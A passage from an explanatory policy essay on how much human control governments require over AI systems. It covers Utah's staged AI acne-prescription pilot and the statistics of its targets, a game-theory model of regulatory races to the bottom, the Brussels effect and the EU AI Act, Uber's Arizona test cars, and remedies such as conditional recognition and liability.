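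A small country may still be right to rely on foreign reviews. It might have nobody who can assess an AI that reads X-rays, and a poor review of its own would protect patients less than a good foreign one. It can accept the foreign certificate and keep some control at home, for example by requiring a radiologist to sign every report until its hospitals have tested the software on their own patients. Britain's proposed exclusion follows similar reasoning, since Britain would accept a foreign regulator's judgement only where that regulator had examined the software on its own merits.

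### Utah's AI prescriptions

Approval usually fixes the level of human control based on the evidence available at the time. Utah is testing letting the level change as evidence comes in. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. The patient answers questions and scans their face from five angles, and the software either proposes a treatment or passes the case to a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of creams and similar skin treatments, and may not treat minors, pregnant patients or severe acne.

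Utah could allow this through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", in which the state relaxes one of its own rules for one company for a limited time. The pilot has three stages, and *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Leib, 2026) gives the patient numbers and the conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Condition for the next stage |
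| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | At least four weeks, 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written state approval |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | At least eight weeks, and the same safety targets and approval |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor checks 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None; the pilot ends in October 2027 |

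The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same schedule of reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs on the later stages, describing daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

For the electricity bill, the equivalent would be an agent that asks before its first payments, then pays and reports each one, and finally pays while its owner checks one payment in ten. Each stage sets a default for patients who do nothing. They can ask for more human control, because a doctor is available through the app at no extra cost, but not for less. After a severe adverse event or a critical system failure, the state requires doctors to resume approving every prescription.

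Acne treatment suits such a trial, since a poor choice of cream usually causes irritation that ends when the patient stops using the cream. Utah's office says it becomes less willing to test AI as the harm from a wrong answer grows and gets harder to undo.

### How much the evidence can show

The first stage includes few patients. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Those limits may be tolerable for acne creams, but 0.6% would mean six serious events per 1,000 patients.

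The agreement target has a similar weakness. Software that doctors would agree with only 93% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% on a test of 100 prescriptions, and about a 10% chance on a test of 300. Utah's office says it wants sustained agreement across hundreds of cases, which is a sensible precaution if the office enforces it.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, but that doesn't show that the recommendations were right or how many patients' skin improved. A doctor who sees the software's proposal first may accept it without much thought, like the testers who approved a dangerous command in the coding experiment. A more informative test would have doctors choose a treatment before seeing the software's choice, then compare results a few months later. Brian Anderson, who heads the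 Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has a broader complaint. *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports his view that the main obstacle for medical AI is a lack of proof that the tools work.

The last stage protects less against rare mistakes. If the software issues one harmful prescription in a month, a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. If it issues five, the chance of including at least one is 41%. Requiring a doctor to review every reported side effect helps, provided patients report them.

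### Who judges the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from Nolla. Its doctors review the prescriptions, and one of them, Zaid Fadul, is also the company's chief medical adviser. Nolla may propose the safety targets, but Utah's AI office and the agency that licenses doctors must approve them. The company reports to the state every month. The state says it verifies the important figures and that outside auditors examine the software's decisions.

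The AI office also has aims that can conflict, since the legislature asked it to learn how people use AI, protect the public and foster innovation. An official who wants the programme to succeed may find it hard to stop a pilot that narrowly misses a target. Publishing targets in advance makes it harder to hide a decision to let such a pilot continue. Targets also vary between pilots, and in another one the office required agreement above 98%, and later above 99%.

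Doctors outside the programme have had less power over it. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

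The officials had a fair point about the first stage, in which the AI could do little harm without a doctor's approval. But the board's objection mattered more for the later stages, when that approval would no longer be needed. The board has since set up a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office. The state has also tightened the Doctronic agreement, which now requires 250 renewals for each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before the company can move to the second stage. This is an improvement because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how well the AI will handle antidepressants.

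A draft law that Utah's AI office posted on 24 November 2026 defines review more strictly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a clinician would have to evaluate each result for the specific patient before the patient received it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or letting a result go ahead unless the clinician stops it would not count, nor would review by someone with too many cases or too little time. Nolla's second and third stages would therefore be autonomous practice under the draft, legal only under a temporary agreement with the state.

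The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls such a system, including its developer, for malpractice. A jury would judge some of the evidence after the harm had happened. This would give the company a reason to be careful even when the state's targets are lenient.

The FDA's role is unclear. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can relax only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, but that doesn't settle whether the software needs review. If the FDA did review it, the agency could reach a different view of the same results. Another state or country could use Utah's figures and still decide that doctors should approve every prescription, because Utah's officials accepted the risk that comes with 95% agreement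 only for patients in Utah.

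## Whether the least restrictive country sets the level for everyone

Utah relaxed one of its rules so that Nolla could test AI prescriptions there. A company that finds one government too strict can often test, seek approval or operate under another with looser rules, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. Governments that want to keep such companies may then loosen their own rules. If enough of them do, in what economists call a race to the bottom, the least restrictive country could set the level of human control for everyone.

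### The race as a game

Suppose two countries, East and West, each choose between a strict and a loose rule on human control for the AI companies that operate there. Both publics prefer the strict rule, which is worth 3 points to each of them. The companies also have 8 points' worth of investment to make. They split it evenly if the two rules are the same, and otherwise put all of it in the country with the looser rule. These numbers are invented.

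| | West is strict | West is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **East is strict** | 7 each | East 3, West 8 |
| **East is loose** | East 8, West 3 | 4 each |

If East and West are both strict, each gets 4 points from investment and 3 from the rule. If West then loosens, it loses 3 points and gains 4, so it moves from 7 to 8. East drops to 3, and can get back to 4 by loosening too. Whatever the other does, each government does better by loosening, so both end up with 4 instead of 7, even though neither has changed its mind about how much human control is best.

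The result depends on whether companies can move. If only a fraction m of the investment is mobile, a country that loosens its rules gains 4m points and still loses 3, so it benefits only when m is above 0.75. Companies can move test programmes fairly easily, but not their customers.

The threshold also depends on how governments count the harm. A new test centre brings jobs that voters can see before the next election, while accidents may come years later. If a government therefore counts only half of the 3 points of harm, it sees a net benefit from loosening once m passes 0.375. The threshold is the same if the government counts all the harm at home but half of it falls abroad. If both are true, the threshold drops to about 0.19, and a race can start even though most companies would stay where they are.

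Governments that deal with each other every year can also agree to stay strict, with each threatening to loosen permanently if another does. With two countries, the agreement holds if governments value next year's points at least a quarter as much as this year's. With ten countries and 4 points of investment for each, the first to loosen could attract all 40 points. The agreement then holds only if governments value next year's points at least 92% as much as this year's, which would be hard for a minister facing an election.

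In practice, governments can choose among many levels of human control, so a government would stop loosening its rule once the further loss in safety outweighed the investment gained. Competition for investment would therefore leave human control below the level the publics want, but not necessarily at the lowest level any country would accept.

The game also gives another reason for a common floor. In the earlier calculation, a floor helped because harm crossed the border. In the game, both countries gain from a floor even if no harm crosses the border, because it stops them from undercutting each other. This applies only if both publics want the strict rule. If West's public is happy with less control, a floor takes away something it values.

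### How strict rules can spread instead

Strict rules sometimes spread through trade. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, because California's strict rules on car emissions influenced cars sold elsewhere in the US. Car makers wanted to sell in California, and building every car to the state's standard could be cheaper than running separate production lines.

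The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the EU. In the Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several. Once they have paid to comply, they may also lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on rivals that don't export. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists five conditions for the effect, which the table applies to a hypothetical EU rule that agents must ask before paying.

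| Condition | What it means | Whether the EU would meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large market | Companies can't afford to give up the customers | Yes |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials have the expertise and powers to enforce the rule | Probably |
| Preference for strict rules | The government wants more control than others do | Uncertain, since the AI Act leaves household payments alone |
| Targets that can't move | Companies can't escape the rule by relocating | Yes for products sold to consumers, no for testing |
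| Non-divisibility | Selling one version is cheaper or easier than selling several | Probably not |

The EU's market is large enough to influence most technology companies. Meta gets 22% of its revenue from Europe and Apple 24%, according to Competition Policy International. The EU's influence varies by industry, however. American car makers sold almost no cars in the EU, so an EU rule on recycling old vehicles had little effect on them, while Korean and Japanese makers adapted to it.

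The fourth condition determines which of the two theories applies. Consumers stay in Europe, so a company has to follow EU rules to sell to them. But capital can leave, and Bradford notes that an EU tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other financial centres. Governments could therefore compete to loosen their rules for AI agents that trade shares for banks, but they probably wouldn't for agents that pay household bills.

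### Whether an approval prompt can be split by country

Companies can't always vary a product or a decision by country. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal collapsed everywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge in one market and stay separate in another. Some American farmers grew only crops the EU allowed because drifting pollen and shared lorries made it hard to keep those crops separate from others. Film distributors, however, easily sold different DVDs in different regions.

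An approval prompt, like the DVD, is easy to vary by country. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) relates the cost of making a separate version to how early in development a company must split its product to satisfy a rule. An early split, such as collecting different training data, means paying twice for much of the work. A late split, such as changing the user interface, costs little. The paper gives human oversight as an example of a requirement that companies might meet with a late change made only in the EU.

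Suppose a developer has 100 million users outside the EU, and would earn 10 euro cents a year more from each if its agent paid bills without asking. A separate version for the EU is worthwhile if it costs less than €10 million a year. Switching on a confirmation prompt for European accounts would cost far less than that. But if the EU required developers to retrain the model so that a supervisor could understand its reasoning, maintaining a second model might cost more, in which case the developer would probably sell the European one everywhere.

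Car software has already split this way. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how Tesla responded to European rules revised in 2018 with an update that cut back Autopilot in the EU and left cars elsewhere unchanged. Tesla did much the same in 2026 when it reduced the speed margin in Europe.

The cost of human oversight can also grow with the number of users. If a rule requires trained staff to review an AI system's decisions, a company needs more staff for each country where it applies the rule. It therefore has a reason to apply the rule only in the EU, even if its software is the same everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to be more willing to adopt the EU's documentation and accuracy requirements worldwide, because companies pay most of the cost of meeting them only once.

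Reputation can override these calculations. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford says that some firms can't risk letting customers think they are less well protected than Europeans. This pressure exists only if customers see the rule as protection. People who wanted to approve payments might resent getting an agent with looser controls than the European version, but few programmers would demand more permission prompts. Meta's Muse asked for approval in both the US and Europe, apparently without any law requiring it, so a strict default can also spread because the company thinks it suits customers.

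Developers can easily change the level of human control from country to country, which keeps loose rules from spreading as well as strict ones. If one country requires agents to ask before paying and its neighbour doesn't, the developer can obey both. A country with a reasonably large market can therefore usually keep the level of human control it wants in consumer products. A small country has less leverage, because the developer may decide that even a version that is easy to make isn't worth supporting.

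### What the AI Act has changed abroad

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news company, analysed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their published policies had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* reports that only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those cited the Act. That makes about 205 companies, of which roughly 96, or about 3% of the whole sample, were based outside the EU.

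The 47% also depends on how many non-EU companies the foundation examined. If they made up three-quarters of the sample, about 4% of non-EU companies cited the Act, compared with 15% of EU companies. American companies were the largest national group among the non-EU companies, at 35%, or about 34. One in five American IT companies in the sample cited the Act.

The Act can bind a company based in Chicago, although Hajdari's article opens by saying that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow it. In *EU AI Act*, the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf separates this legal reach from other ways EU standards spread. If a Chicago company cites the Act because it sells software in Munich, it is obeying the law. The Brussels effect would be the company also giving its Chicago customers the Munich version.

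A company can also cite the Act without changing its product. The foundation worked from public information, so a company could raise its score by publishing a policy. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it. According to the foundation's summary, published by Thomson Reuters, 72% conducted no AI impact assessments.

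Even companies that the Act binds don't always comply. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers found 39 summaries just after enforcement began in August and believed another 20 models should have had one.

A more direct test would be to compare an AI product's settings inside and outside the EU before and after a rule takes effect. Nobody can yet do this for the Act's human oversight duties, because they don't apply until December 2027.

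### The sceptics' case

Sceptics make separate arguments about companies and governments. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, written before the EU adopted the law, argues that companies can write different code for different markets much more easily than they can build a second conveyor belt. A developer of software that reads job applications could follow the Act in the EU and choose which of its rules to adopt elsewhere. The main exceptions would be physical products, such as medical devices, and global platforms like LinkedIn, where employers and applicants from many countries use one connected system.

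*The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, predicts a wider reach for the Act. The group expected large American companies to stay in the EU market and generally comply with the Act even when operating in the US. Its paper covered the rules for general-purpose models, and some of those rules affect how companies develop and test a model. Both forecasts could be right, since a company can use one model everywhere and still show different approval prompts in different countries.

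The think tank CEPA found that few governments had copied the EU's AI Act. Peru had passed laws resembling the Act and Norway was adopting it, while Canada and Brazil had drafted similar frameworks without finishing them. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and Japan preferred lighter approaches. CEPA blames the Act's complexity and the cost of meeting its requirements before launch, and adds that many governments expect more benefit than risk from AI. It also suggests that a single widely reported disaster could lead them to use the Act as a ready-made model.

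Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU will set the standard alone, but does not conclude that its influence will be small. Governments know too little about AI to be sure which rules work, so they may try different ones, watch the results and copy selectively. The EU's AI Act leaves many details open, which would make it a poor finished template for other countries but would let the EU learn from them. If that is right, different national levels of human control produce useful evidence, as long as governments publish the results.

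Spreading the EU's AI Act to other countries might not serve the EU's aims. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act is modelled on product safety law and therefore gives limited protection to fundamental rights. A country that copied it could take on the same paperwork and still give weak protection to people such as rejected job applicants.

### Uber's test cars in Arizona

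In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco, with a human operator behind the wheel. California required a permit for such tests. Uber refused to apply, arguing that its cars needed constant human monitoring and so didn't count as autonomous. The state cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them by lorry to Arizona, which required no special permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company and criticised California for overregulating.

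On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment procedures and for doing too little to stop operators becoming complacent. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The board listed the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing among the other contributing factors. It recommended that the state require companies to submit an application before testing, including a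 plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have independent experts review the applications.

Most of the conditions for a race to loosen rules were present. Uber could move its cars within days, the governor could announce their arrival immediately, and the worst harm came 15 months later. But Arizona had opened its roads to testing in 2015, before the dispute, so Uber's move doesn't show that Arizona loosened its rules to attract the cars.

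California's response fits the race model less well. It kept its permit requirement, and Uber applied for a permit and returned to the state's roads in March 2017. California allowed tests with nobody in the car from April 2018, perhaps partly because companies could go elsewhere, but it required a separate permit for them. California's rules never dropped to Arizona's level, and Waymo later ran driverless taxis in both states.

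California's rules might also not have saved Herzberg. They required operator training and crash reports, but they allowed a single operator in the car, who could have looked at a phone in California too. A permit lets officials ask how a company keeps its operators alert, but this helps only if they do ask and can judge the answer.

### Choosing an approval authority

Car makers in Europe could choose their regulator without relocating, because a type approval from any member state holds throughout the EU. Authorities and testing laboratories earned fees from approvals and tests, so a strict one risked losing customers. Under the rules that applied until 2020, only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it.

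The weaknesses became obvious after September 2015, when Volkswagen admitted using software that recognised emissions tests and made its diesel cars run cleaner during them. Members of the European Parliament who investigated the scandal criticised how little the EU supervised national authorities. In 2016 Germany accused Fiat Chrysler of using similar software, but Italy had approved the cars and defended them, and Germany could not withdraw Italy's approval.

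These cases are weaker evidence of carmakers shopping for leniency than they may seem. Fiat went to the Italian authority and Volkswagen obtained many of its approvals in Germany, so the companies often used their home regulators. The problem may have been that governments were protecting national employers. That is also a form of competition for investment, but a rule against choosing foreign authorities wouldn't have stopped it.

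The EU adopted new vehicle approval rules in 2018 and has applied them since September 2020. Carmakers can still choose which country to ask for approval. But each country must now check cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations, and can restrict a dangerous model without waiting for the authority that approved it. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Carmakers therefore gain less from a lenient approval, because other countries or the Commission may check the car later.

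When other countries recognise a regulator's approval, a company gains more from choosing the right regulator, as Tesla did with its Dutch approval. When regulators don't recognise each other's decisions, a company can still seek approval from the easier one first, as makers of the devices in the study by Hwang and colleagues often did in Europe. Contrary to what a race to the bottom would produce, the FDA kept its own requirements and Europe later tightened its rules, though only after two scandals.

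### Looser AI rules since 2025

Governments have recently loosened or postponed several rules for AI. The European Commission proposed a delay to the AI Act in November 2025, and it became law after the member states gave final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, but that the human oversight duties themselves are unchanged.

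In the US, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the policy depends on Congress or the courts. *The New Rules of AI* (2025), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis published the same month, still listed state legislation as a source of legal risk for companies.

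States that compete for companies can still choose to stay strict, as California did with test cars, but a federal override would take away that choice. Supporters of an override say that companies can't follow fifty different laws and that a large state shouldn't set rules for the whole country. The second complaint makes sense only if a large state's strict rules can spread, which is known as the California effect. The campaign against state laws is therefore partly a reaction to the spread of strict rules.

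Other countries advertise their light rules. Switzerland presents its approach as a way to remain a centre of innovation, and South Korea combines its AI law with tax breaks and research money. CEPA puts the highest Korean fine at 30 million won, about €21,000. The most serious breaches of the EU's AI Act can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Competition or a change of view

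None of these changes proves that governments are racing. A government may ask for less human control because it fears losing investment, or because it now thinks the benefits of that control didn't justify the burden. Anthropic loosened its default after finding that users approved nearly everything and that an automated check caught more of the dangerous commands than users did. A regulator could reach the same conclusion without considering what other countries require.

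One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether a government would still loosen its rules if every other country promised to stay strict. A government that loosens its rules only to keep up with other countries would welcome a common minimum, because it could then keep the rules it prefers, while one that sincerely wants less control would oppose it. Crum notes that the US and Britain declined to sign a joint statement on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, while China and all the EU members supported it. This hints at sincere disagreement, but the statement set no minimum level of human control, and governments refuse to sign declarations for many reasons.

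A race between countries to loosen rules should mostly affect activities that can move, such as testing, training and building data centres. But the duties the EU postponed apply to AI used in Europe, so a Munich employer can't escape them by buying its software from Texas. The Commission also said that companies needed more time because the technical standards were late. This is plausible, since a company can't easily prove that its oversight is adequate before anyone has agreed how to measure it.

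But competitiveness was part of the EU's case too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, lists "burden reduction" and protecting Europe's competitiveness among the phrases used around the amendment. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. The amendment also tightened some rules. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, written for an EU-based research project, it extended restrictions to sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material. A government competing to attract companies could easily ban such material, because few companies want to make it.

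The surveys give little sign that public opinion has shifted towards looser rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found a mismatch between American policy and public preferences, which could result from competition with other countries, lobbying by companies or the convictions of officeholders. Surveys of the public can't distinguish between these causes.

### Reducing regulatory arbitrage

A government can tie its rules to market access by applying them to every product used on its territory, wherever the company is based, as the EU does with the AI Act. A company then can't avoid the rules by moving its head office. In the game, this lowers m, the share of investment that a country can attract by loosening its rules. This approach works best for large markets and does little about testing abroad, because the people at risk are outside the government's territory. A regulator could still ask how a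 company tested its product and refuse results from trials without proper supervision. The FDA already does something similar with drugs, accepting foreign trials as support for an application only if they meet standards of good clinical practice.

Under conditional recognition, a country accepts a foreign approval provided that it can see the evidence, suspend the product if it proves dangerous, and require more human control where local conditions differ. Finland, for instance, might accept a driving system but require hands on the wheel in winter. Companies would lose some of the convenience of a single approval. Siegmann and Anderljung note that countries trading heavily with the EU have good reason to accept its CE mark without further checks, and each condition they added would reduce that benefit. For a small country, the right to see the evidence and suspend the product may be enough.

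Shared incident reports help address delayed or hidden harm. In the game, reports that made a government count all the harm instead of half would return the threshold to 0.75. Since 2021 the US has required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems to the federal regulator, regardless of state rules. With a similar international system for AI agents, a country could learn about wrong payments or cancelled orders in another country before loosening its own rule. The reports would have to include how often people used each agent, because a heavily used agent could otherwise look worse than a rarely used one even if it made mistakes less often. Getting companies to report honestly would also require protections or penalties.

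The last remedy is to make companies pay for harm under the law of the place where it happens. A developer with its headquarters in a lenient country would then still face claims from people elsewhere. If the furniture shop's agent wrongly cancelled the order, the carpenter could sue in country B, though this would help only if a court in country A would enforce the judgment.

It is harder to establish whether liability changes what companies do. Siegmann and Anderljung found little evidence that the EU's old product liability rules had changed companies' behaviour, let alone their products abroad. A developer may simply buy insurance or pass the risk to its customers by contract. Liability also works better when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm. After the Tempe crash, Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator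 eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply them from 9 December 2026. The rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so they would help someone hurt by a driving system but not the carpenter, whose loss is purely commercial. The carpenter would have to rely on contract law, and asking for a deposit would probably be cheaper.
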